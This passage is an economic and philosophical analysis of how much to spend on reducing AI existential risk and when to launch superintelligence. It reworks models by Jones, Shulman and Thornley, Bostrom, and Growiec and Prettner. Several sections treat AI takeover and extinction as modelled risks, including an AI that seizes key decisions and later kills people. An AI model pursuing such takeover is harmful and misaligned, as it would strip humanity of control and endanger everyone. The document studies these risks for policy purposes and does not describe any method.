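The best amount to spend is zero if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones gives an approximate condition for this:

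**effectiveness × T × willingness to pay < 1**

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, which is 0.5 in the baseline. Willingness to pay is the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of income, and is about 0.6. With *T* at 10, the product of the three is 3, which is above 1, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The product also falls below 1 if the risk stays at 1% but safety work is a fifth as effective.

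Since nobody knows the right inputs, he ran the model 10 million times with different values, including risks from 0% to 2% and dates from 5 to 20 years away. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, it was zero in only 13% of runs.

### Ten years of spending for the price of one

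Converting these results to dollars shows that something is wrong with them. In the baseline, the typical American gives up 15.8% of their income for ten years. If their income equals average consumption of $56,000 a year, this costs them about $88,000. The risk falls from 1% to 0.67%, and at $10 million per life, that cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000. The spending costs more than two and a half times what it gains, even before allowing for the ten-year wait.

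The model uses inconsistent units. It values a life at 180 years of consumption but treats all the consumption in a period of *T* years as a single unit, so ten years of safety spending counts as only one year's worth. This has the same effect as valuing a life at $100 million instead of $10 million.

If spending is charged for every year, *T* drops out of the condition for spending nothing, which becomes effectiveness × willingness to pay < 1. In the baseline, that product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero rather than 15.8% of GDP. I calculate roughly that about five in six simulations would also give zero, instead of one in three.

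The correction also changes how a later arrival affects the case. Jones considers dates up to 20 years away, but his equation also works for later ones. The table gives the risk above which some spending is worthwhile. All the figures are new calculations from his exact equation, which gives thresholds a little over a quarter lower than the approximate condition does.

| Years until the danger | Jones's equation as published | Charging for every year of spending | Charging for every year, with people of all ages |
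|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| 35 | 0.5% | 18% | 5.8% |
| 40 | never | never | 7.5% |

In the published equation, a later date *T* leaves fewer years of life to protect but gives society more years to pay for safety work. These effects nearly cancel out, so the threshold barely changes for the first 30 years, then rises steeply as the person's remaining life runs out. Someone using this version could reasonably conclude that timelines hardly matter to a government.

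But the second effect exists only because the extra years of spending cost almost nothing. When each year is given its proper cost, the threshold rises steadily as the danger gets further away, more than tripling between 10 and 30 years. With a 5% risk, some spending is worthwhile only if the danger comes within about 24 years.

### What a single 40-year-old leaves out

The model counts no loss from a catastrophe 40 years away, because the 40-year-old it follows will have just died. But about 61% of people alive today will still be living then, with almost a third of the life-years that people alive today have left still ahead of them. The last column of the table replaces the 40-year-old with the world's survival curve. The threshold then rises much more slowly as the date gets later, and with a 5% risk, spending is worthwhile for dates up to about 31 years away. Americans are older than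 the world average, so their thresholds would be somewhat higher at later dates.

A government that counts every survivor's life at full value, as US agencies do, would have a threshold of about 4% for a danger 40 years away, roughly half the figure in the last column.

Treating the population as a single person also leaves out disagreement about who should pay. If AI arrives in 2056, a taxpayer who is 70 today will probably be dead, while a ten-year-old, who pays no tax yet, has the most to gain. Averaging over the two may justify spending that most older voters would reject if they considered only themselves.

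### How much spending survives the correction

These higher thresholds depend on an extremely pessimistic assumption about safety work, that spending a year of US GDP (about $31 trillion) would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. The first $3 billion would then remove about 0.003% of the risk, a third of even the low level of tractability used for the charity comparisons. At the higher levels of tractability, the thresholds are close to those in the first table, and a risk of 1% is enough.

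So the correction undermines the case for spending huge shares of GDP, but not necessarily the claim that governments spend too little. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. To be worth that much to Americans, the spending has to remove about 0.45% of a 1% risk ten years away, which seems fairly modest. In an interview reported by Gilson (2026), he recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year. To be worth it, ten years of that spending would have to remove about 14% of a 1% risk, or 3% of a 5% risk, and it is much harder to be confident that it would.

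Regulators face the same uncertainty about what safety research achieves, and they have to choose the rules before it is resolved. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk near 1% and to delay AI by no more than a year. In one scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's guesses, a lab that puts all its computing power into safety halves the risk every 2.9 months and needs at least 17 months to get it low enough. If research is less than 57% as productive as in this scenario, no policy can keep both promises.

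### Lashkari's objections

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper for taking on an important question with so little data, but doubted several of its foundations. He thought the pandemic was an imperfect parallel. COVID killed identifiable people and the cost of fighting it was fairly clear, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and what the money would buy is less obvious. Climate change has more predictable trends and more concrete harms than AI, yet the United States spends only about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on it.

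The climate comparison shows that 15.8% would be politically extraordinary, but it isn't good evidence about the right amount, since a country can underspend on both climate change and AI risk. The objection about what the money would buy is stronger, because the case depends heavily on how effective the spending is.

He also questioned the surveys behind the risk estimates. People judge small probabilities badly, and he quoted critics who say that the best-known survey of AI researchers is worded from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction. These doubts matter less for a government than for a donor choosing between AI and malaria nets. If the true risk is 1% rather than 5%, AI work at medium tractability is far less cost-effective than nets but still passes the government's test by a factor of about ten.

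He also asked whether safety spending is separate from the pace of AI development. In the model, people pay for safety by consuming less, and AI arrives on the same date whatever they do. But most of the measures that prominent researchers propose would affect how companies develop AI. If safety means slowing down, people also lose whatever they would have gained from having useful AI sooner.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a lab that can get more computing power for safety by serving its customers less or by doing less research on new capabilities. Serving customers less doesn't change AI's arrival date. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, giving up 11.5% of the services that customers would get during the final 18 months lowers the chance to 51%. The best policy tested that also slows capability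 research lowers it by less than one more percentage point. The percentages come from assumed inputs, but they show that shifting computing power to safety can be useful without delaying AI much.

Lashkari also suggests that a government that especially dislikes unknown odds might plan for the worst plausible risk, which would justify spending more. But Lashkari adds that information about the danger will arrive over time, so it may be better to start with a moderate programme and expand it if the evidence points to greater danger. The model can't represent this approach because it includes only one decision.

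### A ten-year package for the United States

Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem with units by comparing a fixed cost with a fixed benefit. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 17%. This is equivalent to a constant risk of 1.85% per decade.

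If only half of the AI risk Ord estimates is a risk of death and the rest is a risk of losing control, the total falls to about 1.3% a decade.

Their package of measures would cost less than $400 billion and, they think, lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To justify this figure, they imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. In the smallest catastrophe they consider, 5 billion of 9 billion people die, so each American would have a 5/9 chance of dying. A 0.1-point reduction in risk therefore saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Their $646 billion benefit comes from these saved lives, and $517 billion of it goes to Americans alive today.

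Dividing the cost by the benefit gives the smallest cut that still justifies the package:

| Assumptions | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Smallest cut worth $400 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life, 7% discount rate, all Americans | $646 billion | 0.062 points |
| The same, only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 0.077 points |
| $100,000 per life-year, 7% discount rate, only Americans alive today | $330 billion | 0.12 points |
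| $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate, only Americans alive today | $1.3 trillion | 0.031 points |

Under the assumptions behind the $517 billion figure, the cut in risk can shrink by only about a quarter, from one in 1,000 to one in 1,300, before the case fails. That is a thin margin, because the one-in-1,000 figure comes from intuition. With the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 and a 3% discount rate, the cut can shrink by more than two-thirds.

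Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which would meet the threshold by a wide margin. But that is 27% of the risk for the decade, so the package would have to be very effective. The lower bound of 0.1 points, about 5% of the risk, is easier to believe.

The package allows up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Nearly all the rest, which is most of the money, would go to preventing pandemics, for example by developing vaccines in advance and monitoring wastewater for new diseases. The paper argues that the pandemic measures are worth their cost just for preventing outbreaks like COVID, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending achieved nothing.

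Taken alone, the $10 billion for AI is worth its cost if it lowers the decade's risk by 0.002 percentage points, counting only Americans alive today. If Ord's 10% is spread evenly over the century, the AI risk is about 1% a decade, so the spending would have to cut that risk by a five-hundredth. It would cut somewhat more than that at medium tractability and much less at low tractability.

### If most of the AI risk comes later

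AI risk may not be spread evenly over time. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge in a footnote that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than a decade away, although they expect people to be better prepared by then. If there is no AI risk before 2035, the decade's total falls from 1.85% to about 0.8%. To be worth $400 billion to living Americans, the rest of the package would then have to remove almost a tenth of the remaining risk, instead of about 4%.

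Spending on AI now could still lower the risk later, but the benefit would be worth less today. Suppose the danger comes in 30 years, when perhaps 70% of today's Americans will still be alive. At $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, a 0.1-point cut in the risk is worth about $120 billion, so the whole package would have to cut the risk by more than 0.3 points to justify its cost. At a 3% discount rate, a 0.1-point cut is worth about $370 billion, slightly less than the package costs.

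The $10 billion for AI does better than the package as a whole. If all of Ord's 10% risk falls 30 years from now instead of being spread over a century, the risk at that date is ten times as large as in an average decade. Even at the 7% discount rate, the money only has to remove about a thousandth of that risk. Delaying the danger by 30 years weakens the case much less if the danger is just as great when it comes.

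Spreading Ord's estimate evenly gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming decade, which is too low for forecasters with short or middle timelines. Assuming a 5% risk of death if AI arrives, the forecaster whose median is 2030 puts the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2036 at nearly 4%, and the forecaster whose median is 2040 puts it at 2%. The even spread is too high, as the footnote describes, only for the forecaster whose median is 2070, who puts the chance at 0.5%.

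## Counting what successful AI would do for people alive today

The calculations so far have counted almost only the deaths AI might cause, but AI might also save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well could perhaps prevent most of those deaths by ending disease and ageing. Counting these benefits changes the strength of the near-termist case for reducing AI risk, and it can even give near-termists a reason to speed up AI rather than delay it.

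In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out when people alive today should want superintelligence. He compares developing it to surgery that may kill a patient who will certainly die without it. Bostrom, one of the founders of longtermism, deliberately leaves future generations out of the analysis.

### Forty years or 1,400

In Bostrom's simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence now or never does. If it never does, the average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that medicine could, with superintelligence, keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. At that rate, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

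If the launch kills everyone at once with probability *x*, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 = 97.1%**

If successful AI adds only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the limit is much lower:

**x < 1 − 40 ÷ 60 = 33.3%**

People alive today have about 48 years left, which lowers the two limits to 96.6% and 29%. Bostrom's limit also depends on how good life is after AI. If people gain 20 years and life is twice as good as it is now, the limit rises from 33.3% to 66.7%.

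The first limit assumes that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot, so most people must value extra years less as they get more of them. His later models account for this with a curve from health economics, which would lower the simplest model's limit only from 97% to about 93%. The limit would fall much further for someone who thinks that a life of about 70 years is full and that more years add little. Bostrom suspects that people who think this are picturing the illness and loneliness that now come with old age.

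### How long to wait

The world could also launch later, after more safety work. In Bostrom's timing model, each year of waiting costs some people their lives and makes the launch safer for the rest. People die at a constant rate *m* of 1/40 a year until the launch. The risk starts at *P₀* and shrinks at a rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *P₀* × e^(−rt). The expected years of life are:

**(1 − e^(−mt)) ÷ m + e^(−mt) × (1 − P₀e^(−rt)) × 1,400**

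The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second multiplies the share who survive the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years they then gain. The total is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to:

**(m − 1/1,400) ÷ (m + r)**

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the launch should wait until the risk falls to 18.6%. A system that would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if launched today reaches that level after 9.4 years. At a 3% discount rate, the distant centuries of life count for less, so there is less reason to rush, and the launch should wait 11.3 years, until the risk is about 15%. But if life after AI is also twice as good as life now, the wait at the same discount rate is only 6.7 years.

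Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. Fast progress soon finishes the job, and slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme. With progress of 1% a year and a 95% risk, the best wait is about 31 years. (The published table says 14.3, but that repeats the entry next to it and doesn't fit the formula.)

A bigger problem is that the model has too many people dying early. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but 22% of today's population would die within ten years and 39% within twenty, compared with 8% and 17% under the survival curve. The last column of the table is a new calculation that uses the survival curve instead of the constant rate and keeps the rest of the model.

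| Risk removed each year | Risk if launched today | Best wait in Bostrom's model | With a 3% discount rate | With the survival curve, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 20% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 50% | none | 29 years | about 11 years |
| 10% | 5% | none | none | none |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | about 9 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | about 17 years |
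| 50% | 5% | 7 months | 8 months | about 2 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | about 4 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | about 5½ years |

The correction matters most in the middle of the table. With a 20% risk and 10% progress a year, people alive today should wait about nine years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's version. Bostrom is still right that living people lose something by waiting, but they lose much less in the first decade or two than his figures suggest.

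### When AI is far away

Bostrom's fuller model separates the time until AGI exists from any pause before its release, and allows for speeding up AGI development. He assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slows as they use up the easy improvements. He sums up the result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning building AGI quickly and then delaying its release.

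The best launch date in this model doesn't depend on when AGI would otherwise arrive. Suppose safety work removes 5% of the risk each year before AGI exists. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best date is 1.3 years from now, whether AGI would otherwise come in 5, 10 or 20 years. At an 80% risk, the best date is 7.2 years from now, so someone who expects AGI in 5 years should want a delay of about two years, while someone who expects it in 20 should want it almost 13 years sooner.

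If AI arrives after most people alive today have died, it can neither kill them nor save them. A presentist may therefore see the late arrival itself as the problem.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made this point in a discussion there in 2025. He wrote that anyone who doesn't care about future people should prioritize immortality for the current generation, and that building AGI is probably the best way to get it. If AGI takes more than 50 years, he argued, most people alive today will have died by then, so they would have done better to rush it at any risk below about 50%. The survival curve supports this, since half of today's people would die during a wait that long and miss their chance at immortality, even if waiting made AI perfectly safe.

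Habryka himself thinks it unreasonable to ignore future people, and he puts the risk well above 50%. He used the argument to show how much the case for slowing down depends on counting them, though he guessed that the present rush would be a mistake even without them. He said that a 50% risk of extinction would be worth taking if it let living people gain more than about 35 years, but the figure should be 48, because that is how many years they have left on average.

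He also worried that some people seemed to follow the rule of slowing AI only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. A society that kept accepting a 1% risk to save a year would probably be extinct within a century. Another participant replied that building superintelligence is a one-time gamble, and that few similar trade-offs would remain afterwards.

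The same participant thought that a delay of around ten years probably makes sense even for someone who counts only living people. During the delay, the world could use tightly controlled AI systems, no more capable than top human experts, to do safety research and perhaps to reduce deaths from ordinary causes. Counting only living people would also easily justify huge spending on safety, but not the very long pauses that some campaigners want. The participant saw only about a 7% chance that the world would come close to doing as much as this view recommends.

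According to the survival curve, 8% of people alive today would die during a ten-year delay and miss their chance of a much longer life. To make up for that, the delay has to reduce a 50% risk of catastrophe to about 46%, a 20% risk to about 14%, or a 10% risk to about 3%. If the risk is only 5%, ten years is too long to wait even if the delay removes all of it.

### Safer, later or sooner

People often use "reducing AI risk" to mean both making AI safer and slowing it down. A near-termist who counts the benefits of successful AI has to judge these separately, and also consider speeding AI up.

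Making AI safer without delaying it is good for living people at every date at which some of them are still alive. Long lives strengthen the case. The victims of a catastrophe and the children saved by malaria nets would then all have about 1,400 years at stake, so comparing safety work with nets in life-years gives a result closer to comparing them in lives. With medium tractability, where $3 billion removes 0.1% of the risk, the threshold in life-years falls from 16% to about 9% if AI arrives in 20 years, and from 50% to about 15% if it arrives in 50. A late arrival therefore weakens the case for safety work much less than it did when the calculation left out longer lives.

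Waiting another year benefits people alive today only if it reduces the risk of catastrophe enough. The table shows the minimum reduction needed, in percentage points, assuming that success brings 1,400 years of life and nobody discounts the future.

| AI would otherwise arrive in | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2046 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2056 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
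| 2066 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2076 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

People alive today lose more from a delay in launching AI if the launch date is already late, because they will be older by then and dying at a higher rate. They lose less if the chance of catastrophe is high, because they can expect less benefit from the launch.

McAleese guessed that a year of research removes about one percentage point of risk. If so, delay is worthwhile until about 2070 if the risk is 50%, until about 2050 if it is 20%, and until the mid-2040s if it is 5%. Lifland's estimates imply that the risk falls by only a third to half a percentage point a year, which is barely enough to justify delay in the 2030s if the risk is 50%, and too little after that. Both estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes other than death, so the risk of death probably falls by less.

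A short pause just before release looks much better than a general slowdown. With Bostrom's inputs, studying the finished system for 1.3 years roughly halves the risk. A 20% risk would fall by more than nine percentage points, far more than the loss from waiting at any date in the table. The inputs are guesses, but researchers plausibly learn more from the finished system than from its predecessors.

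The figures in the table show how much extra risk a presentist should accept to get AI a year sooner. Someone who expects AI in 2076 and puts the risk at 5% should accept up to 2.4 percentage points more, which makes speeding it up tempting. Someone who expects it in 2036 should accept only 0.8, and may well think that losing a year of safety work in the final decade would add more risk than that. A donor can't do much to speed up AI, because the industry was already spending about $200 billion a year on research by one 2025 estimate. The choice matters more to governments, whose rules on chips, data centres and employment can change the pace.

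All of these figures depend on very long lives. If successful AI adds only 20 years, a year's delay in 2036 is worthwhile at a 5% risk of catastrophe if it lowers that risk by about 0.2 percentage points. At a 20% risk, people should wait even if safety never improves, because they get another year of life before facing the danger. But the long lives don't have to be likely to matter. With just a 10% chance that AI brings them, and no gain otherwise, the reduction needed at a 5% risk is still about 0.6 points. As with tractability, the result comes mostly from a small chance of an enormous benefit.

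Better medicine could also reduce the number of deaths while waiting for superintelligence. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then lead to about as many deaths as a wait of under ten years does now. One LessWrong reader complained that the paper includes eight detailed scenarios for safety progress but no estimate of how likely such a breakthrough is. The complaint is fair, since a good chance of a breakthrough would favour delay. In the discussion with Habryka, another person suggested moving the AI industry's $200 billion to research on ageing, which then received less than $10 billion a year. Habryka guessed that AI would still extend lives faster, because people aren't very good at turning money into medical progress.

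Real delays may also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, such as driving the work to less careful countries or into the military, letting computing power build up so that progress is explosive when it resumes, or turning a short pause into a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. It would be short, though, because the leaders are only months apart. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

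### A gamble on everyone's behalf

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician influenced by Bostrom's earlier work on AI risk, calls that disclaimer a way to avoid responsibility. He argues that readers will remember that rushing is good for them, and that Bostrom can answer any critic by saying he only calculated what one view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future generations for later.

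Responding to similar criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he doesn't endorse the view as a whole. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible and complicated ethics, and that it helps to study the parts one at a time. This approach is reasonable, and his earlier papers studied the opposite view in the same way. But a reader who sees only the comparison with surgery could easily miss how much the argument depends on leaving out future people.

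Critics also object that the model counts only the length and quality of living people's own lives, when those people also want their children to be happy and the world to go on after them. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want AI later for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want it sooner for their grandparents' sake. He says the desire for the world to survive belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

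The first answer is fairly convincing, but the second is a large concession, because a modest wish for humanity to continue can change the result. One reader recalculated the model assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people who care only about themselves should launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy can wait nearly 22 years, when the risk is about 16%.

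Another reader pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same.

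The long lives might also go to only a few people. If one person in a hundred lived to enjoy 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, average life expectancy would rise to about 54 years, and a risk of up to 25% would be acceptable under the simplest model. But 99 people in a hundred could then face a 25% chance of death without gaining any extra years. Because an average doesn't show whether a gamble is fair to those who take it, Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

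The people who decide may be more willing to gamble than most. By Bostrom's reasoning, the old and the sick should want AI sooner than the young, because they can't wait for a safer version. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about his paper, points out that old people hold much of the power in Western politics. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

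### A disaster that comes decades after AI

In Bostrom's model, launching the AI either kills everyone at once or succeeds for good. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also consider AI that takes over the main decisions, makes people rich and kills them much later. This could happen if the AI starts out with good goals that nobody can correct when circumstances change. They ask how much of this risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in exchange for faster economic growth.

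In their main example, consumption grows by 30% a year after the takeover, compared with 1.75% without it. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year and has a risk aversion of 1.5, meaning that extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly as people get richer. The planner would accept:

- a 0.28% risk of extinction at the moment of takeover
- a 1.24% risk of extinction 50 years later, with almost no immediate risk
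- certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover

Delaying the disaster by 50 years makes the planner about 4.4 times as tolerant of risk. Nearly all of that comes from the discount rate, since 50 years at 3% reduces the weight of a loss by a factor of 4.5. If AI didn't lengthen lives, a presentist who doesn't discount would reach a similar figure, because people alive today will have only about a fifth of their life-years left in 50 years. But the longer AI lets people live, the less a delay would raise this presentist's tolerance. With 1,400-year lives, nearly everyone alive at the takeover would still be alive 50 years later, with almost all of those years to lose.

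The planner accepts far less risk than is acceptable in Bostrom's model because the planner gains only consumption, not extra years of life. With a risk aversion of 1.5, consumption can do only a limited amount of good, and ordinary growth gives the planner 99.7% of the value of the best AI future, so there is very little to gain by taking the risk. With a risk aversion of 1, extra consumption loses its value more slowly. The acceptable immediate risk then rises from 0.28% to 45%, and the planner would accept certain extinction after only 42 years.

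Growiec and Prettner prefer the higher level of risk aversion because most studies of individual behaviour support it. A near-termist who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore accept very little risk to get it sooner. The case for hurrying depends on AI greatly extending the lives of people alive today, and on enough of them still being alive to benefit when it arrives.
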